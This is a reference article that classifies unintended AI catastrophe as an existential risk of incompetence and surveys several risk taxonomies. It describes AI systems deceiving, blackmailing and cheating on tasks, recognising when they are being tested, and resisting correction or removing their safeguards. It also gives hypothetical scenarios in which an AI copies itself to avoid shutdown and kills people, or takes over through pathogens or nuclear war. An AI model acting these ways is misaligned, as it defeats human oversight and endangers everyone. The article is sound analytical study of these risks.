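# Reckless and Unforeseen AI Development as an Existential Risk

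## What does it mean to call AI development a risk of incompetence?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers often sort these risks by cause: nature, people who intend harm, and people who make mistakes. They usually treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a risk that arises from human action. A terrorist might use an AI system as a weapon, or a company that wanted only a useful product might build a system that it could not control. The company example illustrates a risk of incompetence, which is a risk of unintended harm from poor skill, care, foresight or governance. Other authors call this error, mistake or accident. The incompetence may be that of the people who build AI, such as engineers and executives, or of those who oversee it, such as regulators and legislators.

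### Existential and recoverable catastrophes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the philosophy paper from which much of the field's vocabulary comes, graded risks by how many people they threaten, how badly they would harm each person and how probable they are. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is endurable if people could recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if the victims would die or suffer irreversible damage to the life they hoped to live. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

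A disaster is existential if humanity could not recover from it, and a high death toll alone does not make it so. Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, along with major global recessions and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. By the same reasoning, an empire that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster even if most people survived its founding. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, used the broader term "catastrophic risk" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treated existential risk as a subset of it. An AI failure that cut off a continent's electricity for a month could therefore be catastrophic without being existential. However, Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argued that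 recoverable harms can accumulate and weaken a society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The ability to recover matters especially for risks of incompetence, because people usually become competent by failing. Car crashes, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the chemical leak at Bhopal all killed people, but left survivors who could change the rules. Bostrom argued that learning from failure does not work for existential risks, since nobody would be left in a position to learn from the error. Developers and governments would need to foresee new kinds of danger and pay for prevention before any disaster had confirmed the danger. They could still learn from smaller failures beforehand, if such failures occur and people take notice.

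### Nature, malice and incompetence

An asteroid large enough to destroy the human species is the clearest example of a natural hazard, a danger that starts without human action. Bostrom's example of malice is a terrorist or tyrant who engineers a "doomsday virus" that spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of those it infects. Torres (2016) described the two human causes in *Agential Risks*, writing that a person with a powerful tool could cause a catastrophe "through error or terror".

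Bostrom's example of error also involves a virus. Australian researchers trying to control pests by designing a contraceptive virus for mice produced a modified mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, so the episode was never an existential threat, but scientists suspected that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier. The researchers had the skill to alter a virus and did not expect the result, so if "incompetence" applies to them at all, it applies to their foresight.

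The same paper includes a version of the story about AI. Bostrom supposed that programmers create a superintelligence, a machine whose intellect far exceeds any human's, and mistakenly give it a goal that leads it to wipe out humankind. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This thought experiment shows only that such a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it. How likely it is depends on how people build AI systems.

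A catastrophe can also result from both intention and error. Bostrom pointed out that states deliberately build nuclear arsenals and keep them ready to fire at short notice, which creates a standing risk of accidental war.

### How developers make an AI system

Programmers wrote older software as a list of instructions, and in principle another programmer could read the list and find the line responsible for a fault. Developers instead train modern AI systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. A network of simple connected units then processes the data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. This first round of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds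 of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. Finally, they attach the model to other software, such as a chat window or a web browser, and release it.

Developers choose the data, the rewards and the tests, and the training process produces the rest. Nobody writes down how the model is to carry out a given task. In the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared the work to "growing" something rather than "building" it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explained how this limits safety engineers. An engineer can assess a power network by listing its generators, lines and breakers, finding how often each one fails, and combining the figures. A trained model does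 not divide into parts of that sort, so engineers cannot calculate its risk in the same way.

Developers may not know what their own AI systems can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to elicit the ability does not show that the model lacks it, as Wisakanto and colleagues noted. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

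Developers may also not know what their system is aiming at. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts misalignment with misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and stresses that misalignment can arise despite good intentions. This happens in at least two ways. A system may satisfy the letter of its objective while defeating the purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. Or it may learn an aim that produces the right behaviour throughout training but the wrong behaviour in new circumstances, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In both cases, the developers cannot observe the system's aim, so they reward the behaviour they can observe and hope that it comes from the aim they had in mind.

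Amodei reported that AI models had already engaged in deception and blackmail and had cheated on software tasks. He rejected the view that such behaviour cannot lead to disaster, and also the view that it must, because theoretical predictions about trained models have often turned out wrong. He considered misalignment a real risk with "a measurable probability of happening". Bad behaviour in a test is good evidence that training can produce unintended conduct, but weaker evidence of a threat to humanity, which would also require a system able to escape human control permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems at that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision.

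The systems that matter most here come from a few frontier developers, the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI systems of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can attempt it, and the habits and judgement of each one matter more than those of an ordinary software firm.

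### The people and the machine

"Incompetence" can refer to the people who make or govern an AI system, or to the system itself. A laboratory that releases a model without adequate tests shows the first kind, as does a legislature that never learns enough about AI to oversee it. A model that invents a legal citation or writes faulty code shows the second. Either kind can occur without the other, since a careful company may know that its model often makes mistakes and offer it only for tasks in which mistakes do little harm, while a careless company may produce a model that rarely makes them.

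The physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the real risk of AI "isn't malice but competence" is easy to misread without this distinction. He made it while answering questions from Reddit users, in an exchange published by Tegmark (2015) as *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI had written that the public fears evil machines, whereas the real danger is that complex code nobody fully understands will behave unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the concern. He answered that a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that humans would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own. He compared humanity to the ants in a valley that an engineer, who does not hate ants, floods for a hydroelectric scheme.

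Hawking's remark is compatible with the idea of a risk of incompetence, though it seems to contradict it when read alone. He was referring to the machine's competence, and his comparison leaves out the machine's makers, since nobody designed the engineer in the valley. People do design an AI system, or at least select its data and rewards, decide which tests are sufficient and set the release date. If they meant to produce a system with safe goals and produced a very able one with dangerous goals, they failed at their own task, however well the system performs at its task, and its ability makes their failure worse.

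One objection is that such a failure need not show poor skill. If nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligent system reliable goals, a team that fails to do so may be as skilled as any other. Any fault would then lie in the decision to build the system before anyone had solved the problem, or in governments' failure to stop it from being built. The definition of a risk of incompetence therefore has to include care, foresight and governance as well as technical skill.

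Wisakanto and colleagues distinguished hazards that arise when an AI system succeeds "at something we don't want" from hazards that arise when it fails at something people do want. The first can be called capability hazards and the second failure hazards. A model that skilfully deceives its supervisors presents a capability hazard, and a medical model that recommends the wrong dose presents a failure hazard. Chin separated this distinction from the question of human intent, which is useful because either hazard can occur with or without a malicious user. A terrorist who gets accurate help with a biological weapon from a model is misusing a capability. A model that efficiently pursues an unintended goal also presents a capability hazard, but nobody wanted the result.

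Wisakanto and colleagues expected capability hazards to cause the larger harms. This is a judgement about future systems, not a measurement, but they gave a reason why such hazards are harder to foresee. Testers can identify failures by comparing a system's output with a standard, such as the right answer, the correct dose or a working program. They have no such standard for unwanted successes, because a capable system may reach its goal in ways that nobody thought to prohibit. The two hazards also combine when a system plans well but poorly understands the side effects of its plans. Such a system can carry out an unsafe plan with great skill, while a weaker planner with the same blind spot would do less damage.

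### Seen and unseen dangers

People who describe AI development as a risk of incompetence often call it both "reckless" and "unforeseen", but these words describe different states of mind, which the law treats differently. A reckless developer knows of a serious danger and goes ahead without good enough reason. An unforeseeing developer does not know of the danger, whether or not a more careful one would have. On Bostrom's account, the mousepox researchers did not foresee the danger. It is harder to say this of the heads of frontier developers. Amodei, who leads a company that builds AI systems, wrote an essay describing at length how such systems might destroy humanity and saying that the risks could be overcome if people acted "decisively and carefully". He therefore foresaw the danger, but whether he was reckless also depends on whether the expected benefits and the precautions justify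 the risk. In the same essay he complained that many American policymakers saw nothing to worry about and that some denied AI posed any risks. If he was right, the developers who caused a catastrophe might have foreseen the danger while the policymakers overseeing them had not.

Foresight also comes in degrees. Wisakanto and colleagues sorted AI risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Developers are aware of the risk of sudden jumps in capability, for example, but do not understand it: past trends give them reason to expect new abilities, but do not show which abilities will appear or what will follow. Nobody is aware of some other risks, and Bostrom's list of extinction scenarios includes a category for these called "Something unforeseen". If a frontier developer expects some dangerous surprise, releases a model, and then meets a surprise that nobody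 had described, it would be true both that no one predicted the failure and that the company knew some sort of failure was likely.

"Incompetence" fits a developer who lacked the knowledge to foresee the danger. It is a less accurate word for one who had that knowledge and disregarded it, because that developer may have all the skill the work requires. The distinction matters because better tests could help a company that does not know its model is dangerous, but would do little to restrain one that knows and releases it anyway.

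## How do general classifications of existential risk place it?

Several researchers have tried to classify every existential risk, from asteroids to tyranny, in a single scheme. Some schemes sort risks by outcome, some by intention and some by what the people responsible knew, so an unintended AI catastrophe falls into a different category in each.

### Sorting by outcome

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks by outcome. A "bang" is a fairly sudden disaster that ends all intelligent life originating on Earth. In a "crunch", human life goes on but people permanently lose the chance to become "posthuman", his word for beings whose technology has given them far greater abilities and much longer lives. A "shriek" is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably changes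 until the things people value have all but vanished.

In this scheme, Bostrom mentioned causes only in his definition of a bang, which may result from "either an accident or a deliberate act of destruction". He also listed asteroid impacts and natural diseases as bangs, so "accident" has to cover events that nobody caused as well as human mistakes.

One of his eleven kinds of bang is a badly programmed superintelligence, the result of a mistake by its makers. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion, and put this one fourth, above a virus engineered by a terrorist or tyrant. The same mistake appears among the shrieks, where a superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals its programmers gave it. In another shriek, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals on purpose. Classifying a catastrophe as a shriek therefore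 doesn't show whether the programmers made a mistake or got what they wanted.

Bostrom compared accident with intent for nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. He ranked deliberate misuse first among the bangs and accidental misuse sixth, because engineers could make an accident very unlikely by taking precautions, such as building machines that cannot copy themselves or that need a chemical not found in the wild. He doubted that engineers would always be free to take these precautions, since armed forces might want the machines for uses that carry an unavoidable risk of accidents. His entry on superintelligence lists no such precautions.

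### Error and terror

The British astronomer Martin Rees popularised dividing risks by whether the harm is intended. He put "Terror, Error, and Environmental Disaster" in the subtitle of the American edition of his 2003 book on threats to humanity. According to Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction* (2006), he told a lecture audience that even one person could cause massive disruption "through error or through terror". He also warned of "global village idiots", by which he meant people with the mentality of an arsonist or a designer of computer viruses rather than incompetent people.

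*Beyond 'Error and Terror'* (Jones, 2023) traces the categories of error and terror through two decades of research. Terror covers attacks with engineered viruses or nuclear devices. Error covers the leak of an altered virus from a laboratory, the accidental release of machines that copy themselves without limit, and Bostrom's badly programmed superintelligence. An AI catastrophe that nobody wants is an error in this scheme.

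In *Our final century*, a filmed interview from 2013, Rees warned of the misuse of new technologies by "error or terror", which counts honest mistakes as misuse. Writers on AI more often reserve "misuse" for people who mean harm. In an essay for the website Edge, Rees linked error to breakdowns that spread through power grids, air traffic control and international finance. Such a breakdown may not result from any one person's mistake.

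The distinction between error and terror covers only human causes, so it leaves out asteroids and volcanoes. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 collection edited by Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković, includes them. It has separate parts for risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. According to a review by Baum (2009), the chapter on AI is under unintended consequences, with climate change, pandemics, physics experiments and social collapse. Nuclear war, biotechnology and nanotechnology are under hostile acts. The editors considered the division fuzzy, because a disaster can result from a mix of intended and unintended acts. A chapter's position therefore reflects how they expected a danger to arise, and does not rule out other ways.

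Not every later scheme separates carelessness from malice. *Apocalypse Next* (2024), a book from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, has separate headings for human ill-will and unplanned systemic crises. But a third heading, the "misuse or consequences of novel technologies", would cover both a malicious user and a careless developer of the same technology.

### When the tool is also an agent

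Torres classified existential risks by cause and combined this with the division between error and terror. Some risks come from nature. Others, such as climate change and the loss of biodiversity, are accidental by-products of industrial civilisation. The rest come from "dual-use" technologies, which people can turn to good or harm. The same centrifuges, for example, can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Unintended harm can therefore be either a by-product, which typically comes from the ordinary activity of whole societies, or an error, which comes from someone handling a powerful tool.

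Torres's main point was that a dangerous tool does nothing without an agent to use it. A world of peaceful, compassionate people with many weapons that could end the species is less likely to destroy itself than a world of warlike people with only one. Counting weapons alone would make the peaceful world seem more dangerous. If a catastrophe did strike the peaceful world, Torres suggested, error would be the more likely cause.

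AI is hard to place in this scheme because it can be either the tool or the agent. Torres defined a tool as any technology an agent could use to achieve its ends, and an agent as any entity that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. Narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks, is a tool of the people who use it. Torres argued that a system with at least human-level intelligence would make its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals, and would therefore be an agent. It would still need tools to destroy humanity. For example, it might take control of automated biology laboratories to make a pathogen, or send false signals to early-warning systems to provoke a nuclear war.

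Classifying a superintelligence as an agent makes its developers' mistakes harder to see. Torres discussed superintelligence under "agential terror", alongside ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states, but thought it more likely to destroy people because they were in its way than out of malevolence. Even a malevolent system could result from a "philosophical or technical failure" by its programmers. The same catastrophe could then count as both terror by the machine and error by its developers. Torres said that programmers who deliberately made a hostile system would also be agential risks, even though the machine would directly cause the harm. By the same reasoning, programmers who made one by mistake would be agents of error.

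A superintelligence might also make its own mistakes, and Torres disputed the assumption that greater intelligence would prevent them. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they caused climate change and created most of the known existential risks without meaning to. This comparison suggests that errors become more dangerous as an agent becomes more powerful. It is only weak evidence that intelligent agents err more often, because humans may have done more damage than other animals simply by being able to do more.

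Torres also described cases that combine malice and error. A doomsday cult preparing an attack could release its pathogen by accident. A state could launch nuclear missiles to gain power, intending great harm but not extinction, and cause extinction because it misjudged how many missiles would bring on a nuclear winter, a long period of cold in which crops fail.

### Sorting by people and knowledge

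In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, proposed a more detailed scheme. It covers extinction only, not the other outcomes that count as existential. They began with three defences that a danger must get past before it can end the species. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. They wrote the probability that a particular risk will cause extinction as

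p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. If c were 10 per cent, g 20 per cent and e 5 per cent, for example, p would be 0.1 per cent. Halving any of the three would halve p.

One scheme classifies existential risks separately for each defence against them. For prevention, it sorts risks by origin, according to how many people are involved in producing the harm and what they know and intend.

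| People involved | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Natural risk | Natural risk | – |
| Few | Unseen risk | Accident risk | Malicious risk |
| Many | Latent risk | Commons risk | Conflict risk |

*Natural risks*, such as a large asteroid or a deadly new disease that arises in nature, start outside human control. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not divide these risks by foresight, and intent does not apply to them because no person causes the harm.

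The next three classes involve few people:

- An *unseen risk* comes from a small group that does not know its activity could cause the harm.
- An *accident risk* comes from a small group that foresaw the harm as a possibility, and partly understood how it might happen, but did not intend it. Examples are a nuclear war that begins with a faulty system and an engineered pathogen that escapes from an experiment despite safety precautions.
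- A *malicious risk* comes from a small group that intends widespread damage. The group need not intend extinction.

The others involve many people:

- A *latent risk* comes from an activity that many people pursue without knowing that it does damage. Asbestos was a latent danger, though never a threat to the species: people used it widely before they learned that it caused illness.
- A *commons risk* comes from many people who know about the damage but carry on, because they fail to coordinate and each bears only part of the cost. A failure to act together against global warming is an example.
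- A *conflict risk* comes from many people who set out to harm others, as in war or genocide. Most do so as a means to some other end.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put the boundary between few and many people at roughly a hundred thousand to a million, and expected risks near it to have features of both categories. They gave a company as an example of a small group, so a frontier developer belongs in the category for few people. Competition among several developers is harder to place, because their combined staff might still count as few, but their failure to coordinate would resemble a commons risk.

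They named advanced AI as a possible unseen risk, along with nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments, because people are most likely to miss a danger when the activity is new. In their scenario, an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and becomes an agent that kills humans to keep them from interfering with its objectives. The scenario also fits their other two classifications. It would become global through "leverage", in which the damage grows enormously in very few steps, and reach everyone through "agency", in which someone or something deliberately seeks people out.

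The label "unseen" applied to the extent that nobody then knew of a learning algorithm that could behave in this way. Developers know more now, and after warnings such as Amodei's, a frontier developer can hardly claim not to have foreseen the possibility. But an accident risk also requires some understanding of how the harm might happen, which developers lack for dangers such as sudden jumps in capability. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that foresight comes in degrees, and that a risk keeps many features of an unseen risk if those doing the work are largely unaware of it, even if they have suspicions or other people know more. Frontier AI development now seems to lie between an unseen risk and an accident risk.

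### One catastrophe with three origins

How this risk is classified depends heavily on the developer's state of mind, as a hypothetical case shows. A company with 300 employees trains an AI system to run chemical plants and connects it to the controls. The system works out that its operators might switch it off, copies itself to computers they cannot reach, and uses the plants to make toxins that kill everyone.

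If nobody at the company had imagined that the system could copy itself, the catastrophe began as an unseen risk. It would probably still count as one even if a researcher elsewhere had published a warning that nobody there had read, because the classification depends mainly on what the people doing the risky work know.

Suppose instead that the company's engineers had described this failure in a memo and built a barrier against it, but the barrier did not hold. The system, the plants and the deaths are the same, but the catastrophe now counts as an accident risk because the company foresaw the danger.

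Finally, if the directors read the memo and connected the system because they wanted it to kill people, the catastrophe is a malicious risk. Their intention must account for the change, since the engineers who built the barrier knew just as much about the danger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledged that knowledge and intention are strictly separate, but they put both on one scale, from ignorance to intent, because nobody can intend a harm without being aware that it is possible.

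The case also shows that the scheme separates people by what they knew and wanted, but not by how careful they were. If the directors had read the memo and connected the system with no barrier, hoping for the best, the catastrophe would still be an accident risk, because they would have foreseen the deaths without intending them. If the company had missed a fault that any competent engineer would have found, the scheme would class the risk as unseen, just as it would for a fault that nobody could have found.

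Writers who classify existential risks mostly write about error, accident, mistake or unseen risk, and seldom about incompetence. The nearest phrase that Jones quoted is "villainous or blundering agents", from a 2019 article by Kuhlemann. One reason they seldom write about incompetence may be that the word adds a judgement that people should have done better, whereas "error" means that something went wrong and "unseen" means that the people involved did not know. The first people to use asbestos caused harm they had not foreseen, but they were incompetent only if they could reasonably have been expected to foresee it.

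### Vulnerability and injustice

Some researchers object to classifying disasters by who caused them and what those people intended. Jones argued that the language of error and terror draws attention to individuals and small groups, although economic, political and legal systems shape their choices. For example, an engineer may skip a test because their company would lose money by waiting. Jones wanted researchers to study these systems as well as individuals.

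Jones also asked who benefits from a risk and who suffers from it, using climate change as the main example. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people were responsible for 52 per cent of cumulative carbon emissions and the poorest half for 7 per cent. The countries most exposed to the damage tend to be poorer ones that contributed least. The grid groups all these people together as "many", however much they emitted. Jones did not extend the example to AI, and the comparison is imperfect because human extinction would spare nobody. But the profits from releasing a dangerous system would go to a few companies and their investors, while everyone would share the risk.

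A different objection is that classifying dangers by their source leaves out the condition of the society they strike. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024; first published in 2018) describes existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes. Exposure is the contact between the two, as when those buildings stand in an earthquake zone. A society with enough weaknesses could collapse slowly, without any spectacular hazard.

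Liu and colleagues used AI as an example, arguing that researchers who concentrate on a superintelligence with the wrong goals look mainly for technical ways to control it and may overlook dangers from weaker systems. AI surveillance could help governments stop someone from engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime repress its people, or expose hidden nuclear forces and so weaken deterrence. Unemployment and propaganda produced with AI might lead frightened governments to regulate badly or stop cooperating with one another. A simple technical remedy could do harm if politicians funded safety research as a symbolic gesture and avoided harder reforms.

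Their scheme also covers the people who oversee AI, whom the grid leaves out because it classifies only those who create a risk. They divided most vulnerabilities by the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. The lack of effective global institutions is an omission, and perverse incentives that prevent governments from coordinating against a known danger are a form of negligence. Incompetent government could cause both. Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, saw growing concern about such failures in the World Economic Forum's surveys. Terrorism and pandemic influenza led the list in 2006, but by 2022 attention had moved towards dangers that people create for themselves, through causes such as poor governance and short-term thinking.

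Liu and colleagues listed misaligned AI under intention, the opposite end of the scale from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' "unseen". The two labels describe different things. Liu and colleagues asked whether people deliberately create or keep the source of the danger, even if they don't want the catastrophe. Developers do this when they build a powerful AI system. Another of their examples is the American policy of keeping missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, which accepts some chance of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence.

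Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discussed the 2018 article and thought their own work served its aim of looking beyond hazards. They classified risks by origin because the people creating a risk usually have the most power to stop it, so prevention is often most effective at the source. For instance, a company that does not know about a danger has to discover it, whereas one that already knows has to act. They covered society's weaknesses elsewhere in their framework, under response and resilience and in a discussion of "risk factors", such as bad global governance, that weaken several defences at once.

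Omitting vulnerability matters more for some hazards than for others. Liu and colleagues granted that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few enormous hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes the region around Earth uninhabitable. They did not include superintelligence among these. If it does belong there, nearly all of humanity's protection would have to come from preventing its creation or making it safe beforehand. If AI is more likely to do its damage gradually, or with the help of existing weaknesses, governments need to know more than the origin of the risk.

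Jones's questions about justice are harder to answer within Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' framework, because none of its three classifications separates the people who profit from a risk from those who bear it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did recognise that future generations have little political representation, and suggested giving them a stronger voice.

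## How do classifications of AI risk place it?

Researchers have also classified the risks of AI alone. These classifications can separate causes that a scheme for every existential risk has to group together, such as a fault in a system's design and a bad command from its user. Most of them cover harms of every size, from a biased hiring tool to human extinction, so a category describes how a harm comes about but does not show that it would be existential.

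### Pathways to a dangerous system

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) presents one of the earliest of these schemes. It sorts AI systems by what made them dangerous and by whether this happened before or after deployment, when people start using the system. The cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, something in the system's environment, or the system itself, if it can modify its own program. These four causes and two stages give eight pathways.

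| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer or hacker sabotages the software during development | A hacker reverses the goal of a medical system, which then tries to cause cancer instead of curing it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misunderstands a command, or a user gives it a badly thought-out one |
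| Environment | Astronomers receive a complete AI program in a signal from another civilisation | A cosmic ray changes the one bit of memory that keeps the system friendly |
| Independently | A system that improves itself develops its own goals | A superhuman system removes the safeguards its designers added |

Risks of incompetence belong mainly to the two pathways for mistakes. Yampolskiy's examples of mistakes made before deployment include simple bugs, goals that disregard human safety, and the failure to build a system that lets its designers correct it. This last mistake makes the others worse because the system may resist repair when designers later discover a bug. The same faults may also go undetected until they do harm after deployment, so one flaw can belong to both stages. Yampolskiy acknowledged that the stages are not clear-cut and that most problems fit more than one category.

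Human mistakes can also lead to the "independently" pathways, since people chose to build a system that could rewrite itself. Like Torres's treatment of superintelligence as an agent, the label shifts attention from the makers to the machine.

Yampolskiy worried most about malice. He wrote that most safety research dealt with poor design, and argued that an AI system made malevolent on purpose would be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because its designer could include every other kind of fault. He added that sceptics could dismiss accidental dangers as side effects that might never appear in real systems, but could not say this of a system designed to be dangerous. These arguments concern how severe deliberate harm could be and how hard it would be to stop, and do not show that malicious designers are more common than careless ones.

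### Foreseeable and preventable failures

Yampolskiy's "by mistake" covers both an error that any engineer might have made and one that a competent engineer would have avoided. Four years later, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, separated the two. They described four levels of "agency", or human intention, behind a failure:

- An *accidental* failure is one that nobody foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen.
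- A *negligent* failure is one that nobody foresaw, although somebody could have and perhaps should have.
- An *intentional* failure is one that somebody caused deliberately but without malice, perhaps expecting a milder result.
- A *malicious* failure is one that somebody started in order to do harm.

Scott and Yampolskiy used a separate scale to rate how hard the failure would have been to prevent: trivially preventable, preventable with some difficulty, preventable with great difficulty, or unpreventable. They also recorded who suffered what kind of harm and the stage at which the fault arose, from concept through design, development, testing and operation to decommissioning. For example, they classed the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car as negligent, preventable with some difficulty, and the result of a fault that arose in testing.

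The preventability scale helps show when "incompetence" is a fair word. A developer who fails to prevent a trivially preventable disaster was probably unskilled or careless. If the mistake was building the system at all, Scott and Yampolskiy could record it at the "concept" stage. They placed the machine uprising in the *Terminator* films partly at this stage. They classed it as both negligent and intentional, and as preventable with great difficulty.

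These judgements are easier to make about a film than about a future AI system. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledged that their ratings of agency and preventability were unavoidably subjective, even for failures that had already happened. Someone rating a future catastrophe would have to guess what the developers could have known and what would have stopped it.

Their four levels also have no place for a reckless developer. Suppose a company knows that its model might escape control, releases it anyway and hopes for the best. The escape is neither accidental nor negligent, because the company foresaw it. It is not malicious either, and "intentional" fits poorly because the company did not deliberately cause it. Scott and Yampolskiy said that they were not using these words in their legal senses, but the gap is serious for frontier AI because some developers have described the dangers themselves.

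### What the creators expected

A different scheme depends less on what developers should have known and more on what they did expect. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, borrowed a method from safety engineers, who list the ways a system could fail by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. If the answers to each question cover every possibility, so do the categories at the end. Critch and Russell applied this to harm on the scale of a whole society, and asked five questions about the people who created the technology:

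1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? If not, the harm comes from *diffusion of responsibility*.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the impact was *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, the harm comes from *willful indifference*.
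5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, the harm is *criminal weaponization*, and if so, it is *state weaponization*.

The first question addresses a weakness that Critch and Russell found in Yampolskiy's pathways, which assume that a system's creators share a single intention. That assumption doesn't fit the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. No single creator had any intention for how the programs would combine. This category is close to what others call structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition without any one actor being clearly at fault.

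Three of the other categories describe unintended harm by a single group, and Critch and Russell illustrated each with a fictional story. In the one for "bigger than expected", developers spend six months testing a chatbot that talks to people about stress. Users say it helps, so the developers put a free version online, and more than half of people in their twenties start using it regularly. The bot often tells users to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. The developers had never tested it on groups of friends, who take the advice more seriously when they all receive it. Groups of friends leave their jobs and colleges together, and unemployment rises.

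In a story that illustrates "worse than expected", a company sells software that helps governments negotiate treaties. The company intends to change the world and expects to improve it. It takes frequent use by officials as a sign that the software works well, and the software learns to increase that use. The software keeps settling small disputes while making the agreements increasingly complex, until the governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

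In the story for "willful indifference", a company's software automatically tries out changes to its products and keeps those that attract more users. It ends up attracting users by making them cause problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether users benefit, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot interpret the software. No regulation requires the company to make it intelligible, and the harm continues.

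The chatbot's developers and the treaty company lacked foresight. The developers misjudged how many people would use the chatbot and how friends would influence one another, and the treaty company misjudged what its software would learn. The company in the third story was careless, since its employees had pointed out the danger and its managers had reason to investigate. Governance also failed in that story, because nobody outside the company could make it explain its software. These failures can overlap. Critch and Russell wrote that indifferent creators make the other kinds of harm more likely, presumably because people who do not care about a danger are less likely to look for it.

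Critch and Russell's questions cover what the creators expected, but not what they should have expected. "Worse than expected" therefore includes both a developer who made every reasonable check and one who made none. Their fourth category, "willful indifference", can also include careful developers. As they noted, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement in 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. An executive who signed it evidently expects the technology to have a major impact and carry a substantial risk. If that executive's company then caused an unintended catastrophe, the questions would place it under "willful indifference", even if the company had spent heavily on precautions that failed.

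Unlike these three stories, the one about diffusion of responsibility might end in extinction. In it, companies automate their management and then almost everything else, because firms that keep human workers cannot compete. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and come to need nothing from people. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down easily, and humanity may perish. The story shows that an extinction nobody wants need not begin with one developer's blunder. But Critch and Russell's stories are illustrations of their categories, not forecasts, so they do not show that extinction is more likely without a single culprit.

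### The organisation and the machine

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, divides catastrophic risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. Carelessness within an organisation falls under organisational risks, which are accidents that arise from human error and complex systems, especially where the safety culture is weak. A laboratory might accidentally leak a dangerous model, neglect safety research or suppress its employees' concerns. A rogue AI is a system that its makers cannot control because it pursues goals of its own.

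Of the main categories in these schemes, organisational risk is closest to what this reference calls a risk of incompetence, but it is narrower because it covers only failures of skill, care and foresight inside a laboratory. It excludes a legislature's failure to regulate AI. If a laboratory releases a system too early because its rivals are about to release theirs, that failure belongs partly to the AI race category. A catastrophe could also involve both organisational risk and a rogue AI, if poor management at a laboratory let a system with dangerous goals reach the public.

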